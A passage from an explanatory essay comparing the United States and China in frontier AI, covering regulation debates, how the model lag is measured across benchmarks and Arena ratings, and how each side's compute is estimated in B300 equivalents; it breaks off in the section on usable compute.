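# What limits the United States and China in AI: chips, money, power and researchers compared with regulation

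## The dispute and what a binding constraint is

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been ahead of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI since 2023. In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated the lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. People in government and industry disagree about what keeps the lead at that length and what could end it. They cite advanced chips, investment, electricity, researchers, how quickly methods spread between companies, and regulation.

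### Two claims about regulation

One side holds that American rules on AI would give China the lead. David Sacks, an AI investor who advises President Trump on technology, has repeatedly argued this. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his warning in June 2026 that the country could lose its lead through overregulation. The next month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see). "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, citing bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

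Trump had already made the argument in an executive order of December 2025, writing that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). He objected mainly to state laws, which he described as a patchwork of 50 regimes that start-ups in particular struggle to follow.

The opposing claim is that safety rules have too little effect to matter compared with chips, money and talent. The blogger Scott Alexander defended it in 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked mainly at California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, bills that would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and report what they find. He concluded that the bills' effect on the race was "too small to matter", and put their cost at perhaps one or two percent of the cost of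 training a model. He worried far more about proposals to sell advanced chips to China, because he thought they could cut an American advantage in computing power from tenfold or more to about twofold. Wilson (2024) made the same argument in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimating that a good set of pre-release safety tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini model.

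The two claims are largely about different rules, so they conflict less than they seem to. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of advanced models. The final version allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). His objection there was to waiting. Alexander's estimate covers publishing, testing and reporting, but not the cost of a long wait for government approval, so a person could accept both views. The claims overlap slightly because Trump's December order also dealt with disclosure. It told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosure in unconstitutional ways and the Federal Communications Commission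 to consider a national disclosure standard.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, accepts most of his premises but disputes how he counts the cost of compliance and rejects his total. It argues that compliance work slows everyone else down by adding coordination and caution. Its example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. The author thinks they slow the business by far more than 2.5%. This is plausible, but the reply doesn't measure the slowdown, and Facebook's lawyers handle a great deal besides one disclosure statute. Alexander's figure also includes an allowance for complexity and delay. The reply does establish that the dollar cost of compliance may be a poor guide to how much delay it causes.

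Others point to different causes. The investor Vinod Khosla reacted to Kimi K3 by blaming immigration policy, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”* (2026). Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers could coordinate a slowdown without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he paired that proposal with "holding the line on export controls", the US rules that require a license to send advanced chips to China.

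A strong Chinese model such as Kimi K3 is evidence that the lag is short, at least on some tasks, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Moonshot also released the model only six weeks after the June order, so the order had had little time to affect anything.

### How a frontier model is made

An AI developer first needs chips. Building a model takes so many simple calculations that only specialized chips working in parallel can finish them in a reasonable time. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. The processing power these chips supply is usually called compute. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), training went from using two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. A cluster that large must be housed in a data center, a building with cooling equipment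 and fast links between the machines, and it needs as much electricity as a city.

Researchers choose the structure of the model, write the training software and run many small experiments to find out which ideas to try in a large training run. The better methods they find let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which people in the field call algorithmic progress. Methods spread between companies through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The remaining input is data: text, computer code, images and, increasingly, problems whose answers a computer can check.

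With these, the developer trains the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the software adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on a large cluster. In post-training, researchers give the model examples of good answers, let it attempt tasks, and reinforce whatever led to success. They then test the model's abilities and look for dangers. Wilson describes teams that pose as malicious users, and studies of how much a model helps someone with a task such as building a bomb. After release, the developer also needs compute for every answer the model gives users.

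Training its best model takes only a fraction of a developer's chips, and the rest run experiments and serve users. RAND compares chips to factory equipment, since a firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product but cannot make it in volume or try many others. By the same reasoning, a country short of chips can still train a competitive model, but it will run fewer experiments, have fewer companies at the frontier and serve fewer users. The inputs also depend on one another. Users bring in revenue, which pays for chips and salaries. Wang observes in Freedom Frequency that many Chinese researchers move to the United States partly for the pay and partly for greater access to compute.

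### The relaxation test

All of these inputs are necessary, so listing them cannot explain the size of the lead. A test from economics can explain it by estimating how much the result would improve if one input increased while the others stayed at their current levels. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would improve the result most.

Take an invented developer with 100,000 chips and 500 megawatts (MW) of power, and suppose that every 1,000 chips need 2 MW, cooling included. The power is enough for 250,000 chips. The number of chips the developer can run is the smaller of two figures, the chips it owns and the chips it can power:

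chips running = min(chips owned, 500 × MW of power)

| Chips owned | Power | Chips running |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 MW | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 550 MW | 100,000 |
| 110,000 | 500 MW | 110,000 |
| 300,000 | 500 MW | 250,000 |
| 330,000 | 500 MW | 250,000 |
| 300,000 | 550 MW | 275,000 |

At the start, chips are the binding constraint because 10% more chips would increase the number in use by 10%, while 10% more power would change nothing. Once the developer owns 300,000 chips, power becomes the binding constraint. Another 30,000 chips would sit unused, but 10% more power would bring 25,000 idle chips into use.

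In practice, one input can partly replace another. RAND estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with higher energy costs. A country with plenty of power can therefore use weaker chips if it can get enough of them. Skilled researchers can also find methods that use less compute. More of almost any input therefore helps a little, and the test identifies the one that helps most.

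The answer also depends on what counts as an equal increase. Increasing a large developer's chip supply by 10% may cost billions of dollars, while issuing 10% more visas to researchers costs the government very little. A policymaker may care more about the input they can change than the one with the largest effect, which is presumably why Chhabra added the word "controllable".

A regulation is not an input, but the same test works for it. The test measures how many months the lead would grow if the rule were removed and nothing else changed. A ban on data centers would affect the lead by limiting construction and power. A disclosure law mostly takes up staff time. Pre-release review, meaning government access to a model or approval of it before the public can use it, can directly delay release.

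The United States and China can therefore have different binding constraints. Wang, in Freedom Frequency, describes China as "severely compute-constrained" and says it has added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States since 2020. On that account, DeepSeek would gain a lot from a shipment of Nvidia's newest chips and little from another power station. American developers get those chips but may struggle to find the electricity to run them. This makes adding up each country's advantages a poor way to predict which will lead.

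The binding constraint can also change over time. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that it already has. They say the American lead rested largely on chips, data and capital until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The release showed everyone that the approach worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later, and in their account the contest shifted toward methods, where Chinese developers could innovate. The four-month gap is good evidence that methods spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that chips stopped being a binding constraint. Models of this kind use a lot of compute for each answer, and Wang, writing two years after o1, still names compute as the one giant constraint on China.

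An input can be vital without being binding. Nobody can train a model without electricity, but more of it would not help the developer in the first row of the table. Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient" in frontier models. That may well be right, but it does not show that compute determines the size of the lead. Showing this would require evidence that extra compute would gain more months than extra money, power or researchers. An input that takes up little of the budget can also be binding, as when a missing grid connection delays the use of a building full of chips.

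### Leading in models, leading in use, and the objection to "race"

A country can have the best models and still make less use of them than its rival. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander divides the contest into compute, models and applications, and expects China to do best in applications because of its strength in manufacturing and infrastructure. RAND reaches nearly the opposite view. If AI systems are a kind of virtual employee, the number a country can put to work depends on its compute, and the United States had about ten times as much as China in 2025. RAND sees the chips that run the models as the limit on adoption, while Alexander is thinking of the factories, schools and hospitals that would have to change how they work.

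The following sections measure the lead in models as the number of months between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. This measure leaves out some drawbacks of regulation. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as Alexander describes it, would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to carry out yearly assessments for discrimination. Such a law could slow the adoption of AI across the economy without affecting the lead in models.

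Some scholars reject the idea of a race. Arbel and Tokson argue that a race has a finish line, as the race to the Moon did, and that AI has none. Knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up the follower too. Customers switch easily between models, which makes it hard to turn an early lead into lasting dominance. Arbel and Tokson allow for exceptions such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leads have lasted for decades because the know-how lies in factories and long practice. Those machines make the chips that AI depends on, so a lead in compute could last even if a lead in models does not. Alexander argues more simply in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that Thomas Edison may have "won" electricity, but every developed country has it today.

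*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) accepts for the sake of argument that countries are in a race, but rejects the conclusion that they must give up safety rules to win it. That conclusion depends on three premises, all of which Abiri denies: that a lead lasts, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that speed without safeguards makes a country safer. Against the first, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. However, the gap in scores does not measure how far one country is behind in time, and scores tend to bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

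The case against the race framing is weakest if AI can speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months might then compound. Arbel and Tokson considered this possibility in May 2026 and expected diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His account makes a compounding lead harder to dismiss, though faster progress could still run into the limits Arbel and Tokson expected. Researchers can measure the lead and look for its causes without settling the dispute over the race, which is about how much each month of lead matters.

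## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI collects many of the results in a yearly survey, the AI Index. The 2025 edition compared the best American and Chinese scores on four benchmarks then in wide use. The American lead, in percentage points, had shrunk on all of them.

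| Benchmark | Content | Lead at end of 2023 | Lead at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | University-level questions that combine text and images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Chinese models improved a great deal during 2024. But the table makes their catch-up look more complete than it was, because by the end of that year the best models from both countries were close to full marks on most of these tests. If the weaker of two models scores 95%, the stronger can lead by at most five points. The lead shrank least on MMMU, the one of the four tests where top scores were then furthest from full marks.

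The 2025 edition also used Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. On this measure, the top American model's lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These are probably the figures that Abiri cites. The lead was 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which says the gap has "effectively closed".

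This 2.7% isn't comparable with the gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, though some press reports present it as a decline from them. The 2023 gaps are differences in the share of correct answers on MMLU and HumanEval, while the 2.7% compares two ratings that Arena calculates from votes. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, uses Arena ratings for both dates. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 the difference was 39 points. That is still a large change, but a gap in Arena points needs explaining.

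### What 39 Arena points mean

In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503. The top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. On a scale of this kind, the difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer the higher-rated model:

share of votes for the higher-rated model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

With a difference of 39, the exponent is −0.0975. Ten to that power is about 0.80, so the share is 1 / 1.80, or about 56%. Leaving ties aside, voters would pick Claude Opus 4.6 over Dola-Seed in about 56 comparisons out of 100.

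| Date | American lead in Arena points | Expected share of votes for the American model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | more than 300 | 85% or more |
| February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 39 | 56% |

The percentage gap has little meaning because the scale has no natural zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. The two models would then have 2,503 and 2,464 points, a gap of 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 8.4%, and voters would still prefer the American model 56% of the time. Stanford HAI gives the best closed model a 49-point lead over the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). It reports that lead as 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% in the main text, probably because it divided by the higher rating in the summary and the lower one in the main text.

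Older ratings also change when Arena recalculates them. The 2025 edition put the American lead in February 2025 at 1.7%, while the 2026 edition puts it at five points, or 0.4%, for the same month. The newer figures correct for style, such as the length and formatting of an answer, and this may account for the difference.

The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, which is 98 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap equals roughly five months of American progress. "Effectively closed" is a fair description of what a casual user would notice, but Chinese models could still be several months behind.

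### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time. It starts out too hard, so that every model fails, and ends up too easy. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that a model's score depends on the distance between them:

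expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The slope s describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise once models become capable enough for it. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. It can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models connect them. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 link tests 1 and 3. As with Arena, the zero is arbitrary. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.

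An invented example with two tests, both with a slope of 0.2, shows the advantage over raw scores:

| Model | Capability | Score on easy test (difficulty 130) | Score on hard test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 88% | 12% |
| B | 150 | 98% | 50% |
| C | 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

Model C is as far ahead of B as B is ahead of A. On the easy test, C leads B by less than two percentage points, so a reader would think B had almost caught up. On the hard test, C leads B by 38 points.

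At the end of 2024, the American lead on MMLU was 0.3 points. But in the October 2025 version of its index, Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, at 132 and OpenAI's o1 at 141. DeepSeek-V3 fell between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and o1-preview, from September, so it was about three to six months behind. Chinese developers still trailed, but they were much closer than they had been a year earlier.

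### Seven months on average

Epoch AI calculates the lag from the index by taking the best Chinese model available each day and finding how long ago the leading American model was last no better. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The lag grows by a day every day, then drops when a better Chinese model comes out. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

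Every model that topped the index during that time was American, but Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. Both can be true, because Stanford HAI relies mainly on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A few points can decide which model is first there. The index measures success on tasks that have right answers, and a model can win more votes without doing better on those tasks.

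By Epoch's rule, its later scores put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 about five months behind American models when it came out on April 20, 2026. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, but no American model was clearly above Kimi K2.6 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. The estimate is loose, because Epoch's range of uncertainty for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

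Epoch AI has also measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. From January 2023 to October 2025, it was three months, or about seven points.

The four-month estimate depends on how Epoch treats uncertainty in test scores. Suppose American developers release models that score 100 in January, 110 in June and 120 in October, and a Chinese developer releases one that scores 109 in December. Under a strict rule, the lag is six months, because the best American score was last below 109 just before the June release. But if the tests are too imprecise to separate 109 from 110, the Chinese model is level with the June model, which was the best American model until October, so the lag is two months. Epoch used a lenient rule. It redrew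 its benchmark results at random many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the draws. When Epoch instead required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

### Readings from 2026

The shortest current estimate of the gap is about three months, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which keeps models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model available to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

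Moonshot's lag was shorter than 93 days. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and another 29 days had passed when Raschka calculated the figure. The headline of EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says the model reached the American level "within 93 days", which wrongly includes those 29 days. The lag was only 52 days when Moonshot released the model on October 23, before publishing the weights. Raschka's figures for earlier Chinese models, all measured at the publication of their weights, are 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. On this index, new Chinese releases have been following American ones more closely.

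The lag can also be estimated from the length of the tasks models can finish. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and put the lag of open-weight models at about 4.4 months. In Mozilla's fit, the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). The task length for open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months, so the gap would shrink if both trends held. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

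The US government estimates a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that CAISI tested the model on a suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. NIST reported that an earlier CAISI evaluation also found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones. CAISI has a stake in the comparison, since its tasks include advancing American leadership in AI. The estimate also covers only one developer, so China's lag would be shorter if another Chinese model, such as Kimi K2.6, which came out that April, were better than DeepSeek's.

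#### Cybersecurity

Chinese models have looked weaker at attacking computer systems, an ability governments watch closely. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly tested Kimi K3. One of their benchmarks, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

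Days earlier, analysts had suggested that Kimi K3 could narrow the American lead to weeks, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). A model can be weeks behind in the work its developer concentrated on and much further behind elsewhere. The 44-point difference can't be converted into months without knowing how fast American scores had been rising.

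By the autumn another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, had a stronger model for this kind of work, GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applied Epoch's method to cybersecurity benchmarks in October 2026. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, and its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They write that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete attacks on its own, and that the first model with this ability was Claude Mythos Preview, announced about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and they do not say that the two models are equally good. They also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, which agrees with Barry's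 ranking.

#### The range at the end of 2026

Broader estimates from November 2026 also give a longer lag than Raschka's. Wang puts the overall American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) warned in a Tom's Hardware analysis, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, of a lag of up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
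|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average (6 by the strict rule) |
| NIST | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about 8 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
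| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Wang | November 2026 | The American lead as a whole | 6 to 9 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, many benchmarks | about 3 months |

The estimates in the table suggest that Chinese models were three to nine months behind at the end of 2026. It is less clear whether the lag is still shrinking. It fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about four months in January 2025, with DeepSeek-R1. Since then, it has shrunk in Raschka's figures, but Epoch's average for open-weight models has risen slightly.

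### Why the measures disagree

Most of the disagreement seems to come from which tests people use. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The most likely explanation is that developers train their models for the public tests. A developer can train a model on similar problems, or choose among versions of it by their public scores, without making it equally better at other work. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident, so that a model has in effect seen the answers. Epoch also suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily for public benchmarks, and warns that its own estimate of the gap may therefore be too low.

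American developers tune for public benchmarks too, so the bias depends only on how much more the Chinese developers do it. The private tests may also happen to cover skills in which Chinese models are weaker. With about 110 results across 17 benchmarks, these explanations are hard to separate. Still, the difference of about four months is large enough to reconcile most of the estimates. If it applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka's three months would become about seven, in the middle of Wang's range. Nobody has shown that it does, so the difference only justifies treating three months as a low estimate.

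Even on a single benchmark, the lag can depend on the threshold an analyst chooses. A commenter on the LessWrong post calculated that one set of results would put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind if it were matched with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and eight to nine months behind if it were matched with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro, which had somewhat lower scores. The person who replied agreed with the calculation and conceded that some of the thresholds might be judgment calls. CAISI's estimate of eight months for the same model falls within that range.

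Saturated tests make the lag look shorter, as MMLU did in 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* uses different benchmarks for different periods and sets the best result in each period to 100. In its first period, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, scored 95.5. On those tests, open-weight models had caught up. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview, and a comparison that stopped at GPT-4o would have missed the new lead. Changing the tests solves that problem but makes it harder to compare one period with the next.

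Votes reflect more than a model's ability. Visitors to Arena often ask for things that several models do well, then choose the answer they like better. Developers can also adapt to the site. In work cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies gain an advantage in the rankings if they can test or swap versions of a model outside the public record, and that training on more Arena-style data raises scores on tests derived from Arena. Kimi K3's win in blind comparisons of front-end coding was also based on votes, so it is good evidence that people liked the websites it built but weak evidence about its ability to do research or find flaws in software.

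#### Open-weight models as a stand-in for China

Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. Epoch considers the two gaps similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. This was a reasonable approximation in 2026. On Arena, the top Chinese model in March was closed, but it led Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5 by only ten points. On Epoch's index in April, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 was slightly ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

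The open-weight lag is a less accurate substitute for the Chinese lag in earlier years. From 2023 to late 2025, Epoch's average lag was three months for open-weight models but seven for Chinese ones. Differences in method explain some of this gap, and strong American open-weight models probably explain more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July 2024, by Raschka's count. Chinese open-weight models have since overtaken American ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers begin to keep their strongest models closed, open-weight estimates will make China look further behind than it is.

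#### Models that the public cannot use

All of these measurements rely on models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch gives this as another reason its estimate may be too low. Anthropic, for instance, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that defend computer systems, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

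Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so the error depends on which side waits longer:

true lag = measured lag + American wait before release − Chinese wait before release

If the measured lag is three months, and American developers hold a finished model for three months before release while Chinese developers hold theirs for one, the true lag is five months. Outsiders rarely know how long either group waits. A regulation that made American developers wait an extra month before release would shorten the measured lag by a month, even if their research continued at the same speed and the true lag stayed the same.

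## How much compute each side's developers can use

In December 2026, Pilz and Khan published estimates for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute individual developers can use. They estimated that the top five American developers averaged 1.37 million B300 equivalents each, and the top five Chinese developers averaged 130,000. One B300 equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia B300 chip. The ratio of American to Chinese compute was therefore about 10 to 1. Pilz and Khan's 80% interval for the ratio runs from 6 to 18, so they see a one-in-five chance that the true ratio lies outside that range.

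### Putting different chips on one scale

Counting chips would be misleading because new chips are several times as fast as old ones. The Institute for Progress estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's Hopper chips supplied just over half as much compute as the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B300. A Hopper chip is less than half as fast as a Blackwell chip, so Hoppers probably outnumbered Blackwells despite supplying less compute.

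To convert a stock of chips, an analyst applies this formula to each type and adds up the results:

B300 equivalents = number of chips × (speed of the chip / speed of a B300)

Speed here means calculations per second. With 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, a B300 can do about 2,500 trillion calculations a second and an H100, a Hopper chip, about 990 trillion. One H100 is therefore about 0.4 B300 equivalents. The table compares three Hopper chips with the B300, using approximate figures from Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and limited its processing speed to satisfy export controls.

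| Chip | Processing speed | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| H100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| H20 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The conversion uses only the first column of figures, and those figures depend on the number format. The B300 has special circuits for 4-bit numbers and Hopper chips do not, so its advantage over them is larger for work that can use 4-bit numbers.

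### What the scale leaves out

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. It matters most when a model is writing an answer, because the model produces text one fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.

Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters of one byte each, and a chip must read all of them to produce each fragment of text. A B300 reads about eight trillion bytes a second, so it can produce at most 160 fragments a second for a single user. Its processors could handle about 25,000 a second, at two calculations per parameter, so they are idle most of the time. An H20 reads half as fast and produces 80 fragments a second. If hundreds of people use the model at once, each reading of the parameters can serve all of them, and processing speed becomes the limit. The H20 then produces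 about one-seventeenth (0.06) as much as the B300. An H20 could therefore be worth half a B300 or 0.06 of one, depending on the job, but the conversion always uses 0.06.

The choice between processing speed and memory bandwidth affects the comparison between countries because Chinese developers rely more on older and restricted chips. A hypothetical Chinese developer with 100,000 H200s and 100,000 H20s would have 46,000 B300 equivalents by processing speed but 110,000 by memory bandwidth. An American developer with 460,000 B300s would lead it by 10 to 1 on the first measure but only 4.2 to 1 on the second. Pilz and Khan found a smaller drop for the real top five developers, from 10 to 1 by processing speed to 6.2 to 1 by memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is more relevant to serving users and to the part of post-training in which a model attempts many tasks, while processing speed is more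 relevant to pretraining, which processes a lot of text in parallel.

The number of chips needed to hold a model depends on how much memory each chip has. A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each fits on four B300s but needs 13 H100s. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so training speed also depends on the links between them. Nvidia's newest systems join 72 chips with very fast links, while its older servers join eight. A developer with only the older servers may train a very large model more slowly than one with the newest systems, even if both have the same number of B300 equivalents.

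Software can also favor the American side. Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, and engineers need time to make it run well on others. As an invented example, if American developers got 40% of their chips' theoretical speed and Chinese developers got 30%, a ratio of 10 to 1 on paper would be about 13 to 1 in practice. Ignoring software can therefore understate the American lead, even though other omissions may overstate it.

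Some comparisons include more than processing speed. In an earlier report, the Institute for Progress compared the cost of training clusters, adjusting for both processing speed and memory bandwidth. It estimated that a cluster of B30As, a chip Nvidia might have sold to China, would have cost only about 20% more than an equivalent cluster of B300s. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looked at data transfer as well as processing and found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on a range of measures but still faced major bottlenecks. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports using compute as the main measure of the competition but warns against measuring whatever is easiest to quantify. That warning also applies to B300 equivalents, because they are based on processing speed, which is listed on a chip's specification sheet.

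### Location, user and developer

Pilz and Khan's ratio also depends on how they assign chips to countries. The United States leads by 11 to 1 if they count each chip where it is located, and by 8.1 to 1 if they count it in the home country of the company using it. The main reason is probably that Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

The two ratios give a rough idea of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. If American companies use about as much compute as is located in the United States, then Chinese companies use 36% more than is located in China (11 / 8.1 = 1.36), so about a quarter of their compute is abroad. The true share would be higher if American companies use a lot of chips overseas, since those chips would raise the American total in the count by user.

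The top five American developers have about 10 times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers, while the ratio for all users is 8.1 to 1. The top American developers' share of their country's compute is therefore about 1.3 times the top Chinese developers' share of theirs. Chinese compute seems either to be spread over more companies or to be used more for work other than building frontier models.

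A government that wanted to seize or direct chips in a crisis would care most about where they are. The count by user is more useful for judging AI's effect on each economy. Competition between frontier models depends on how much compute each developer can use, so the figures for the top five are the most useful for comparing it, but they are also the hardest to estimate.

### The evidence behind the estimates

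A developer can use the chips it owns, minus those it rents to others, plus those it rents from others:

usable compute = owned − rented out + rented in

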